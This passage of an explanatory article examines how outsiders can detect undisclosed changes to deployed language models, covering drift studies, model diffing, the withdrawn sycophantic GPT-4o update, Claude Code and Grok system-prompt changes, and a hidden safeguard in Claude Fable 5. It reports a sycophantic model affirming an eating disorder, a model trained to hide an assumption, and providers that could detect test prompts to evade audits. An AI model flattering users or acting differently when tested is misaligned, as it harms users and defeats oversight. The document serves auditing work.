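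Labelling by hand is practical for a few hundred responses but not for several thousand, so testers usually have a language model act as judge. The judge's mistakes matter most when the change is small. Suppose it mislabels 5% of refusals as answers and 5% of answers as refusals. A true rise from 98% to 99% then looks like a rise from 93.2% to 94.1%, and the tester needs about 11,500 prompts per version to detect the change, instead of 2,300.

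More prompts won't help if the judge makes mistakes at different rates on the two versions. In March 2023 GPT-4 tended to explain its refusals in a paragraph, and in June it tended to apologise in one sentence. A judge that sometimes mistook a long explanation for an answer would have found fewer answers in June even if GPT-4 had refused the same questions. The tester can guard against this by labelling some responses from each version by hand and checking that the judge's error rates match.

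### Did GPT-4 get worse?

The study by Chen and colleagues became famous mainly for its results on mathematics and programming, rather than its findings on sensitive questions. Many people read it as proof that GPT-4 had deteriorated, but the mathematics and programming results depended heavily on how the researchers measured performance.

| GPT-4 task | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Is this number prime? (500 numbers, all prime) | 97.6% correct | 2.4% correct |
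| The same question, with non-primes added in a later revision | 84% correct | 51% correct |
| 50 easy programming problems, answers submitted exactly as written | 52% passed | 10% passed |
| The same answers with any text around the code removed | 52% passed | 70% passed |

In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) pointed out that a model could score 100% on the original mathematics test by always answering that the number was prime. They tested the models on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". The two versions of GPT-3.5 did the reverse. They argued that all four versions were equally bad at the task and that the update had only changed which answer GPT-4 guessed.

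The 84% in the revised study doesn't fit that account well, since a model that always guessed "prime" would get about half of a balanced test right. The choice of composites may explain the difference. Narayanan and Kapoor used only products of two primes, with no factor below 30, so that a model could not take shortcuts such as checking the last digit. The March version may have had some real ability to tell easier composites from primes, which a later version could then lose.

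The programming result reversed when the code was tested without its formatting. The June version had started to put formatting marks around its code, probably so that it would display properly in a chat window, and LeetCode, the site that ran the programs, rejected them because of the marks. With the marks removed, more of the June programs passed than the March ones, though with only 50 problems the improvement could be luck. Both measurements are correct. The update would have broken the product of a company that fed GPT-4's output straight into other software, but a programmer copying code out of a chat window would have noticed no harm and perhaps a slight improvement.

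More broadly, Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the study measured behaviour, but many readers took it to measure capability. Fine-tuning can easily change how a model responds to a particular prompt without changing what it is able to do. The same caution applies to safety claims. A model that refuses more cyberattack requests may know as much about cyberattacks as before, and GPT-4's answers to disguised questions in June 2023 suggest that it still had the knowledge it was withholding.

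### From averages to subgroups

A benchmark average can also hide changes that cancel out. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell by about four percentage points between March and June 2023, but 12.2% of its answers changed. Some changes corrected earlier mistakes and others introduced new ones.

In *Model ChangeLists*, Eyuboglu, Goel and colleagues (2024) looked for these hidden changes in six commercial updates made between 2020 and 2022. Three were to image-tagging services from Microsoft, Google and EveryPixel, and three to language models from OpenAI, Cohere and AI21. The developers had described the updates briefly. Microsoft's notes for one mentioned only "general performance and AI quality improvements".

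Their software grouped similar examples and picked out the groups, called slices, where the old and new versions performed differently. A person then proposed a description for each slice, such as "black and white images", and labelled a few examples to check that the description fitted. The researchers put the results into a searchable list so that customers could look up the kind of data they cared about.

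They found that performance had changed significantly on over 100 slices and had got worse on 63 of them. Google's service, for example, improved overall but became 17.7 percentage points less accurate at tagging people in black and white images. A newspaper using it to sort archive photographs would have been worse off after the update. OpenAI's update to GPT-3 raised its average score on question answering by 0.038 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the average doesn't show that the model did better on 21.2% of the questions and worse on 14%.

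This method needs a dataset with known correct answers and finds only changes in performance on that dataset. It would not detect that a model had become ruder or had started recommending a particular product.

### Searching for differences without an answer key

Model diffing is a family of methods that search for differences between two models without being told what to look for. Some versions need the weights, but Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, studied versions that need only text. The simpler of their two methods works as follows:

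1. Send both models the same 1,000 prompts, taken from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and save one answer from each.
2. For each pair of answers, ask another language model to list the differences, such as "Model A is more formal".
3. Replace the names of the two models with a placeholder, turn each difference into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and group similar ones into clusters.
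4. Ask the language model to sum up each cluster as one testable hypothesis.
5. Assign the hypothesis to whichever model accounts for most of the differences in the cluster. Drop the cluster if that share is below 65%.
6. Check the hypotheses on 500 new prompts. A judge sees each pair of answers in random order and decides which one fits the hypothesis better, or that neither does. It doesn't know which model the hypothesis favours.

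The last step matters because a search through thousands of small differences will turn up some patterns by chance. Kempf and colleagues give each hypothesis two scores:

> frequency = (pairs where the judge picks either answer) / (all pairs)
>
> accuracy = (pairs where the judge picks the predicted model) / (pairs where the judge picks either answer)

An accuracy of 50% is no better than chance. A hypothesis can be very accurate and still apply to very few prompts, and testers looking for dangerous behaviour often want to find such hypotheses.

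The other method has a separate language model read the answers. A sparse autoencoder then splits that model's internal activity into features people can interpret, and the method finds those that occur more often in one set of answers than in the other. The two methods were about equally accurate, but the sparse autoencoder tended to produce narrower descriptions, some about individual punctuation marks.

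### Two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite

Kempf and colleagues compared the stable version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a preview version from September 2025. With each method, they found differences they describe as previously undocumented. The preview used more tables, headings and mathematical notation, while the stable version wrote more continuous, conversational prose.

For the hypothesis about tables, the judge saw a difference in 57 of the 500 new pairs (a frequency of 11.4%) and picked the preview in 55 of those (an accuracy of 96.5%). The researchers then checked the answers without a judge. Tables appeared in 0.7% of the stable version's answers and 13.9% of the preview's, and equations in the LaTeX typesetting language appeared in 5.2% and 11.1%. If Google had claimed that nothing else changed, either count would have refuted it.

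Other findings were weaker. The hypotheses from the simpler method had an average accuracy of only 63.4% on the two Geminis, so many of them were not much better than guesses. This is a good reason to treat the output of model diffing as a list of leads and to count the behaviour directly wherever possible. Three language models rated how interesting the hypotheses were and gave the one about tables the lowest possible score. But a change in the use of tables might matter to customers whose software has to read the answers, as the formatting marks in GPT-4's code did.

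### Two models with known changes

Nobody outside Google knows how many differences the search missed in the Gemini models. Kempf and colleagues therefore also tried it on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known behaviour.

The first was a small Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Both methods detected that it gave harmful advice, even though the prompts were ordinary conversations not chosen to elicit it. The simpler method's hypothesis about this applied to only 17 of the 500 new prompts (3.4%), but the judge picked the right model every time. That method also found that the fine-tuned model's answers were much shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496.

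The second was a Gemma model trained to assume, without saying so, that the user is a woman. Neither method found this. They reported that the model gave shorter and more repetitive answers, which was true but was a side effect of the training.

The researchers found that the model did show the assumption when asked a suitable question, such as what to wear to a wedding. But another model rated only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts as likely to bring it out. The researchers collected 200 answers to each of the 57 from both the original and the fine-tuned model. The assumption appeared in less than 7% of the answers from each model, with no significant difference. A repeat with 513 suitable prompts from a larger sample gave the same result.

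The judge was unreliable here too. Two answers about visiting Morocco recommended modest clothing, "especially for women", but the judge marked only one of them as assuming a female user.

Kempf and colleagues think that prompts written to bring out such assumptions might still reveal the behaviour, and that access to the model's internals could plausibly have done so. But a tester has to suspect something about gender before writing prompts about it, and is then testing a particular hypothesis rather than searching openly.

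### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is the best-documented case of a developer missing a change in its own model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the update on 25 April, saying it "improved both intelligence and personality". According to Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025), OpenAI published no new benchmark scores because the improvements were hard to quantify, and the new version was available in ChatGPT but not yet through the API. This left outsiders without a measurable claim to check or a convenient way to test the model.

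OpenAI had been slightly more specific a month earlier. Its notes for the previous GPT-4o update were a single tweet, which Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, reproduced with some frustration. The tweet promised "Fewer emojis", which anyone can check by counting, but it also promised "Improved intuition and creativity", which can't be checked that way.

OpenAI published its first account of what went wrong, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April. The company said it had meant to make the model's default personality more intuitive and effective, but had given too much weight to short-term feedback, and the model had become flattering and insincere. Willison called the post "relatively thin".

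OpenAI published a much fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. The company disclosed that the update had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback and memory and fresher data, and that each had looked beneficial by itself. One used the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT as an extra reward in training. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

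OpenAI had compared the old and new versions before the launch. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was "slightly off", but they were more concerned about tone and style. None of the evaluations used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the positive results and later called this "the wrong call".

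So a company with both versions, full access to the weights and a large set of tests still missed the most important effect of its update, because it hadn't tested for that effect. An open search like the one by Kempf and colleagues might have caught the problem, since the behaviour was common enough for the public to notice within days. OpenAI wrote that the model had been validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. DeepLearning.AI's article *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts an example from Bloomberg in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger, and it supplied them.

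The timing would have made outside testing difficult. OpenAI rolled out the update on 24 and 25 April, changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to reduce the flattery, and on Monday began a rollback to the old version that took about 24 hours. A tester who sampled GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Friday and again on Monday could have been comparing the update with the same update under a new system prompt, or with the old version.

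OpenAI also admitted that it hadn't proactively announced the update, because it expected the effect to be subtle, and that its release notes hadn't contained enough information. It promised to announce changes to ChatGPT's models whether or not they were subtle, and to explain the known limitations of incremental updates. Explaining limitations would help outsiders a lot, because a known limitation gives them something specific to test. But its note on the GPT-5.5 Instant update of 28 May 2026 listed improvements in style and the removal of a writing tool called canvas, and no known limitations.

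### Zero cases in a thousand prompts

Suppose a tester sends version 2.1 a thousand prompts about cooking and tax and finds no unwanted refusals. The true rate could still be above zero. If the model wrongly refuses a share p of such prompts, the chance of seeing no cases in n prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible:

> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

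A model that wrongly refuses 0.3% of requests has about a one in twenty chance of passing a test of a thousand prompts without a single wrongful refusal. On a service that handles a million such requests a day, that rate would mean 3,000 wrongful refusals daily. To rule out a rate of one in a million with the same confidence, the tester would need about three million prompts without a single case.

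The limit also applies only to the kind of prompt the tester sampled. Of a thousand WildChat prompts, only 57 were relevant to the hidden assumption about gender, and finding zero cases in 57 prompts would rule out only rates above about 5%. If a behaviour depends on a rare trigger, an ordinary sample may contain no relevant prompts.

An update may well change answers outside the announced area. In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) gave open-weight models updates that were each meant to affect one kind of question, and recorded which multiple-choice answers changed. When they used LoRA to adapt a model to medicine or law, or to teach it a new company rule, only about 7% to 36% of the changed answers were in the intended area.

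One update taught a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to file science and technology news under "Business", but it also changed 21.8% of the model's answers to questions unrelated to sorting news. "Business" had always been option C in the training examples, and the model had partly learned to prefer the letter C. Shuffling the options during training cut the unintended changes to 7.9%.

The medical update to the same model was harder to spot. It changed 9.9% of the answers to non-medical questions, but accuracy on those questions rose by 1.1 percentage points, so a tester looking only at average accuracy would have seen a small improvement. On 720 unsafe prompts, the medical updates to this model and a Llama model changed whether the model refused in 1.4% to 2.1% of cases. When the researchers reran the original models in different batches, that figure was 0.3% to 1.0%.

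Variation between runs of an unchanged model is a much bigger problem for open-ended conversation. On 2,000 chat prompts, changing only the batch size altered the substance of 21% of one model's answers and 11% of the other's, as judged by a language model. The claim that nothing else behaves differently, taken literally, would be false even if nobody had updated the model. Usama and Qadir could not certify any update on this kind of output.

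They propose a weaker claim that a tester could check. Before training, the developer specifies which inputs the update is meant to affect and publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of that specification, so that it can't change the specification afterwards. A tester with access to both versions then samples prompts that the update isn't meant to affect and counts the changed decisions. By the same arithmetic as before, the tester needs at least 149 prompts with no changed decisions to show with 95% confidence that the rate of change is below 2%. The prompts don't need correct answers, because the tester only compares the two versions.

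None of the ordinary LoRA updates could meet even a 5% limit. Most met it when the researchers also trained the model to keep its old decisions on a sample of other prompts. Checking those updates took between a few hundred and a few thousand prompts. In the invented release note, the developer could replace "Nothing else has changed" with a statement that at most 5% of decisions on a named set of other requests have changed.

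Even that statement could hide a serious change, because 5% is an average. In one experiment, Usama and Qadir taught the Qwen model a set of false facts while training it to keep its other decisions. Overall, 5.3% of its answers outside the intended area changed, but about 90% changed on questions closely related to the false facts. They recommend setting a separate limit for each group of questions that matters, so somebody must again name those groups in advance.

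## Changes made outside the weights

A developer can truthfully say that a model has not changed even when its users are getting noticeably worse answers, because "the model" usually means the weights. Every part of the serving system around the weights can change separately, and who can notice a change depends on which part changed. Chauvin and colleagues, who monitor APIs from outside, count a new system prompt as a change, just as they do fine-tuning.

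| What changes | API customer | Chat-app user | Holder of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Usually writes their own. If a host adds text, the count of input tokens may rise | Different tone, length or refusals, with no view of the prompt | Same file, but can try a published prompt on it |
| Reasoning effort (how long the model thinks before answering) | Can set it in the request, so only a new default matters | Faster, shallower answers | Same file |
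| Context handling (how much of the earlier conversation the model receives) | Usually sends the history, so controls most of it | Forgetfulness and repetition | Same file |
| Quantization | Text tests may catch 4-bit copies but often miss 8-bit ones | Perhaps a few more mistakes | Original file unchanged, but can compare its answers with the API's |
| Inference software | Shifted log probabilities or garbled text | Garbled text or odd wording | Same file, but can run it on trusted software and compare |
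| Routing (which model and server handle a request) | Answers that vary more than usual | Problems that other users don't have | Same file, with no record of where a request went |

White-box access is normally the strongest kind, but if a developer changed only something outside the weights, an outsider comparing the weight files from before and after the update would find no difference. They could conclude only that any change in the model's behavior came from elsewhere.

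Quantization is a borderline case, because the server computes with rounded copies of the weights while the original file stays unchanged. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran three API tests on quantized copies of a Qwen and a Llama model. All three missed both 8-bit copies, but the two text-based tests, model equality testing and the rank-based test, detected both 4-bit copies. Detection also depends on the prompt. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), 42% of a small 4-bit model's answers revealed the change on a prompt with widely varying answers, compared with 6%, about the false-alarm rate, on a prompt with predictable answers. Benchmark scores are a poor substitute for these tests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* points out that a provider that hasn't disclosed its temperature setting can blame a low score on that setting.

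### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, runs on the user's computer and sends requests to Claude models over the API. For about six weeks in the spring of 2026, users complained that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in late April, traced the complaints to three changes in the product.

On 4 March the developer lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because at high effort the model sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared to freeze. In the developer's own tests, medium effort had slightly lowered the model's intelligence and made waits much shorter. The developer reversed the change on 7 April.

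On 26 March Anthropic began clearing the model's old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so that they would be quicker and cheaper to resume. This should have happened once per session, but a bug repeated it on every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

On 16 April the developer added a system prompt instruction to limit text between tool calls to 25 words, and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. It removed the instruction on 20 April.

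Anthropic announced the lower effort setting in a dialog box inside the program. The postmortem mentions no notice to users of the other two changes. The dialog box didn't reach everyone. One user wrote on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, that they learned of the new default only after the output "nosedived" and they had lost perhaps a day's work. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* quotes another commenter, who objected to Anthropic changing the system prompt after publishing benchmark scores obtained with an older one. This complaint about correspondence applies even if the weights stayed the same.

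The three changes affected different users at different times. Someone who never left a session idle for an hour would not have encountered the caching bug, and someone who had manually set the effort level to high would not have noticed the new default. Together, the complaints looked like a broad and inconsistent decline. Anthropic started investigating in early March but at first had trouble distinguishing the reports from ordinary variation in user feedback.

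Anthropic's internal checks missed the problems for several reasons. Many staff used a different build of Claude Code from the public one. An internal experiment with message queuing made the caching bug hard to reproduce, and an unrelated change to how the program displayed thinking suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. The faulty code passed human and automated review, unit tests and end-to-end tests. The company took more than a week to find the cause.

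Anthropic had tested the 25-word limit for several weeks without seeing any sign of harm. It ran a broader set of evaluations only during the investigation, when it removed lines of the prompt one at a time. One evaluation, which it doesn't name, showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. An outsider would have struggled to detect a drop of that size. By the formula for comparing refusal rates, detecting a fall in pass rate from 80% to 77% takes about 2,900 tasks per version.

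### What outsiders had to take on trust

Anthropic wrote in its postmortem that the API was not affected and that it had immediately confirmed that the "inference layer" was also unaffected. InfoQ reported that the weights were unaffected too, which is probably right, but the postmortem doesn't mention weights.

Outsiders could have checked some of it. Anyone already monitoring Opus 4.6 through the API would have had evidence on whether its answers shifted in those weeks. Users of Claude Code can also read its traffic through a proxy, because the program runs on their own machines. Claude Code sent the effort level as a parameter in its requests, and after the bug took effect, each request included an instruction to keep only the latest block of reasoning. A user who had saved those requests could have confirmed both changes. Users of an ordinary chat app can't do this, because the developer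 assembles the full request on its own servers.

A Reddit user reported that the brevity instructions were still in the system prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them, and InfoQ treats this as confirmed. However, the user quotes the phrase "short and concise", which is not in the line Anthropic withdrew. Anthropic may have removed that line and left an older instruction in place, in which case both accounts would be true.

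### What users' own logs showed

Some users had measured the decline before Anthropic explained it. In early April, benvanik (2026) analysed 6,852 Claude Code sessions and used Claude to write up the results in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*. The model read 6.6 files for every edit it made between 30 January and 12 February, and 2.0 between 8 and 23 March. The share of edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%.

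The analysis blamed a change in early March that hid the model's thinking from users. Each block of thinking carries a signature, which closely tracked the length of the text where the text was also visible (a correlation of 0.97). From the signatures, benvanik estimated that the typical block had already shrunk by 67% in late February.

Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, who posts on Hacker News as bcherny, replied that the hiding affected only the display. He pointed to two other changes: the lower effort setting, which he dated to 3 March, and adaptive thinking, which became the default on 9 February with Opus 4.6. Adaptive thinking lets the model decide how long to think.

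The timing of the decline fits adaptive thinking better than any cause in the postmortem. Files read per edit fell from 5.2 in the week of 9 February to 2.8 the following week, more than two weeks before the effort change. The logs end on 1 April, so they cover only the first week of the caching bug and none of the period under the 25-word limit. InfoQ's view that the reported symptoms "align closely" with Anthropic's three causes is therefore too strong.

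The logs can't establish the cause either, though they are good evidence that this user's experience got worse. The ratio had already dropped from 21.8 to 6.3 between the first two weeks of data, before adaptive thinking became the default, so the baseline was unstable. The user also ran one to three sessions at a time in February, but five to ten or more in March. And if the sessions moved to Opus 4.6 when it came out, the weights changed as well.

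### Server faults in August and September 2025

The Claude Code changes left the API alone, according to Anthropic, but a set of faults the year before had reached API customers and app users alike. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises the company's account:

- A routing error sent some requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.
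- A configuration error on servers using Google's TPU chips corrupted the output of Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 from 25 to 28 August, and of Sonnet 4 until 2 September.
- A compiler bug disrupted the step that shortlists the likeliest next tokens, and affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that some answers contained odd characters or broken code, while others were just worse than they should have been. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware, so two customers using the same model name on the same day could have received answers of quite different quality.

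Anthropic also depended on outsiders to notice bugs in Sonnet 4. In an entry published on 9 September in *Model output quality* (2025), its public incident log, the company dated one of the bugs to 5 August, five weeks earlier. It also thanked users for detailed reports that helped isolate the bugs.

Anthropic also said that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Regular API tests could show whether answers get worse at busy hours, but they couldn't show whether anyone intended it. In 2026, a commenter also questioned Anthropic's motive for clearing old reasoning from idle sessions, suspecting that it did so to save money rather than to reduce waiting times.

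### Three changes to Grok's prompt

In February 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, briefly left out unflattering mentions of Musk and Donald Trump because of a change to its system prompt. According to *xAI blames Grok's obsession with white genocide on an 'unauthorized modification'*, the xAI engineering lead Igor Babuschkin said that a rogue employee had told Grok to ignore sources that mentioned either man spreading misinformation. xAI reversed the change when users pointed it out.

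At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed the prompt again, and Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI called the change unauthorised, and it had bypassed the company's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI promised stricter checks and a team to watch for incidents around the clock. It also started publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub so that the public could review every change, as VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reports.

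In July, xAI had to reverse further prompt changes after Grok gave racist responses (The Decoder, *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses*, 2025). xAI had been publishing its prompts for nearly two months by then, but this evidently hadn't prevented a bad change.

In February and May, outsiders saw Grok's behaviour change, but the explanation came from xAI. *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) points out that xAI never released the altered May prompt. Without it, outsiders can't run Grok with the same prompt to check whether it produces the same behaviour.

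### Is the published prompt the one in use?

Most developers keep their system prompts confidential, partly to protect their own work and partly to make attacks harder, according to *Prompt Governance?* (2026). xAI and Anthropic publish theirs. But a prompt posted on a website has no technical link to the one a server loads, so outsiders still have to trust the developer that the two match.

Leaked prompts offer a rough comparison. Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026), in *Configuration, Not Conscience*, matched the published prompts for five Claude models with leaked versions. The published texts averaged 3,080 words and the leaked ones 20,215. For four of the models, between 76% and 94% of the published five-word sequences also appeared in the leaked text. For Sonnet 4.6 the figure was only 38%. Most of the extra material in the leaked files concerned tools, and safety policy took up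 about 35% of the published text but only 9% of the leaked text. (The software that sorted the text was right on 35 of 48 passages in a small check, so these shares are approximate.)

If the leaks are genuine, the published prompts are mostly accurate but far from complete, and they make Claude's instructions look more focused on safety than they are. But outsiders can't verify the leaks either. *AISPA* (2026), another study of leaked prompts, notes the same limitation in its own collection. The overlap between the leaked and published prompts is weaker evidence that the leaks are genuine than it looks, because a forger could have copied the published text.

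### Testing for a prompt through the answers

A more direct check is to send the published prompt through the API along with some questions, put the same questions to the chat app, and compare the answers. A statistical test that Kröger and Barkett describe could make that comparison. Its original purpose was to tell whether a service uses a known system prompt, and they adapted it to detect political or religious steering over time. It works as follows:

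1. Ask both sides the same questions several times each. Kröger and Barkett used five questions per topic.
2. Use an embedding model to turn each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. Average the vectors on each side to get μ₁ and μ₂, and compute their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction:

> s = (μ₁ · μ₂) / (‖μ₁‖ ‖μ₂‖)

4. Run a permutation test, shuffling the answers to each question between the two sides. If s is lower than chance would produce, conclude that the prompts differ.

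With short invented prompts, the test detected 73 of 77 religiously biased versions on GPT-4o and 76 of 77 on Claude Sonnet 4, with one false alarm in 23 unchanged pairs on each model. It did about as well when the prompt told the model that it believed a conspiracy theory and should not mention this belief. Kröger and Barkett then wrote one altered version of Grok 4's published prompt, with a conservative Christian worldview. The test caught the change in all 37 trials and raised no false alarms in 13 unchanged pairs.

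That is a strong result for one heavy-handed edit, but it doesn't show that the test would catch a subtle one. The test averages over all five questions, so an instruction that affects only one of them shifts the average a fifth as much as one that affects all five equally. The February instruction about Musk and Trump might not have affected any of the five. Yet even a typing error in the prompt can produce a detectable shift. An app may differ from the API in its tools, reasoning effort or memory of past chats, and any of these could produce a mismatch even when the published prompt is genuine. The method also assumes that the app and the API use the same weights.

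Wang and colleagues show that adding a short system prompt can cause tests to wrongly report a different model. They kept the weights of five small models fixed and added a system message containing a single space. Model equality testing wrongly reported a different model in three of the five cases. With a customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens, Zhu and colleagues' rank-based test made the same error for all five models.

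Wang and colleagues' own test looks at which tools a model chooses rather than how it words its answers. It offers the model several tools that do the same job, such as four calendar functions with identical descriptions, and records how often it picks each one. With 20 such choices repeated 50 times, the test distinguished all 630 pairs of different models. Across three added system messages, it gave one false alarm in 15 cases, compared with ten for model equality testing. If a text test raises an alarm and the tool test doesn't, a new prompt or new software is a likelier explanation than a different model. The pairs were separately released models, though, so a light fine-tune might also leave the tool choices unchanged.

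Token counts provide separate evidence. An API normally reports how many input tokens it processed, and if the model's tokenizer is public, a tester can count the tokens in their own message. A constant surplus in the API's count means that the host has added something to the input. Wang and colleagues found a surplus of 1 to 25 tokens on nine of 75 endpoints for open-weight models. The surplus gives the length of the addition but not its content, and the method depends on the host reporting the count honestly.

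A developer could also watermark its published system prompt to show that the prompt is in use. *PromptCOS* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes a watermark that an auditor can check from text answers alone, though it is meant for owners who suspect that someone has stolen their prompt. The developer could still keep the watermark and add another instruction beside it. To rule that out, outsiders would need evidence from the server itself, such as an attestation covering the whole prompt.

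## Changes that reach only some requests

A tester who compares a model's answers from May and June sees only the answers the provider sends them. The tests described so far assume everyone else's answers come from the same model under the same settings. If a provider changes the model only for some customers or subjects, a tester whose requests are unaffected will find nothing, and one whose requests are affected may report a change that most customers never see.

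Providers often change the model for only some requests, for ordinary reasons. They release updates gradually, so two customers using the same model name on the same day can get different models. They also run A/B tests, giving some users a new version and comparing the results. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company ran such tests before releasing the models, analysing 40,000 conversations per model on its chat service and another 40,000 on Claude Code. Some users presumably tried the new models before Anthropic announced them. Load balancing can also give customers different models. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, a study of model substitution by Cai and colleagues, gives the example of a provider short of capacity that reroutes requests to a less busy variant fine-tuned on different data.

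What a tester sees depends on how the provider's system picks the requests:

| What decides which version a request gets | Example | What a tester sees |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | A random tenth of requests go to a cheaper model | A diluted change, in any large sample |
| The account | A/B test or gradual rollout | All of the change or none of it |
| Server load | Rerouting at busy times | A change that comes and goes |
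| The subject of the request | A safeguard for one topic | Nothing, unless the test prompts touch that topic |
| Signs of a test | A provider recognises published test prompts | The genuine model |

If a developer assigns versions by account, sending more requests from the same account won't help a tester reach the new version. If 5% of accounts get the new version, a tester needs 59 accounts for a 95% chance that at least one of them gets it. Few outside testers have that many, although a group of customers who pooled their records might.

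### When a tenth of requests go elsewhere

Suppose a provider sends a random share ε of requests to a different model. The answers then come from a mixture:

> P(served) = (1 − ε) · P(claimed) + ε · P(other)

If a fraction ε of requests goes to the changed model, the gap between the served answers and the claimed ones is ε times the gap between the two models. The MMD, the distance that model equality testing uses, depends on the square of that gap, so it is multiplied by ε². In the earlier example, the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.90 to 0.85 and the MMD was 0.005. If only a tenth of requests go to the changed model, the overall probability of "Yes" is 0.895 and the MMD is 0.00005, a hundred times smaller.

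The chance variation in the MMD shrinks only in proportion to the number of answers, so the tester needs roughly 100 times as many. A tester who counts "Yes" answers would need about 58,000 answers from each period instead of about 700. That is closer to 85 times as many, because answers vary slightly less at 0.895 than at 0.85. If the provider substitutes one request in a hundred, the tester needs about 10,000 times as many answers.

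Cai and colleagues measured the loss of power by mixing answers from two 70-billion-parameter Llama models with answers from 8-bit copies of the same models, then running model equality testing on 100 simulated samples of each mixture. When one answer in five came from the 8-bit copy, the test's power fell to about 5%, the same as its false-alarm rate. By the ε² rule, the tester would need about 25 times as many answers to make up for the dilution.

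A dishonest provider could hide a change even better by detecting tests. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that watches for repeated prompts or known benchmark questions and answers them with the genuine model, including its log probabilities, while other customers get the cheaper one. For the tester, ε is then zero, so no sample is large enough to reveal the change. Many tests are easy to spot because they need repeated answers to the same prompt. The researchers constructed these scenarios and don't accuse any company of doing this.

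### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It has the same weights as Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use, but more safeguards. Anthropic said in its launch post that Fable's new classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). When a classifier flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, would answer instead, and Anthropic promised to tell the user every time. It said the switch happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

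A fourth safeguard appeared only in the system card, on page 13 of 319. Anthropic has since rewritten that passage, but *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), an essay posted the day after the release, reproduces the original in full. The safeguard applied to requests "targeting frontier LLM development", such as building the systems that train large language models or designing chips for machine learning. Fable would still answer these requests, but less effectively. Anthropic named three possible methods:

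- modifying the prompt
- steering vectors, which push a model's internal activity in a chosen direction
- parameter-efficient fine-tuning, a family of methods that includes LoRA.

It stated that "these safeguards will not be visible to the user" and estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

This safeguard is easy to confuse with the one against distillation, which was visible from the start. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that the hidden safeguard switched users to a less capable model, but Anthropic had written in the original passage that Fable would not fall back to a different model. The difference matters to a tester because a switch to Opus replaces the whole model, while a steering vector leaves Fable in place and only makes it worse at one kind of work.

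The launch post was therefore incomplete, and one sentence in it was misleading. Anthropic wrote that in the 95% or more of sessions with no fallback, Fable performed effectively as well as Mythos. Those sessions would have included ones where the hidden safeguard weakened Fable's responses, since it caused no fallback. The sentence may have been true on average, because the safeguard affected only 0.03% of traffic. But a researcher building a training pipeline would have wrongly concluded from it that, without a fallback, Fable would do that work about as well as Mythos.

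Anthropic gave two reasons for the safeguard. It worried about speeding up other developers, who might build equally risky systems without matching safeguards. It also pointed out that its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and argued that a technical barrier would stop the people most willing to break those terms. Later that week, a spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the safeguards would also protect national security by keeping foreign adversaries from using Claude to optimise their own chips. Anthropic hadn't mentioned foreign adversaries in the original passage.

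### Criticism and reversal

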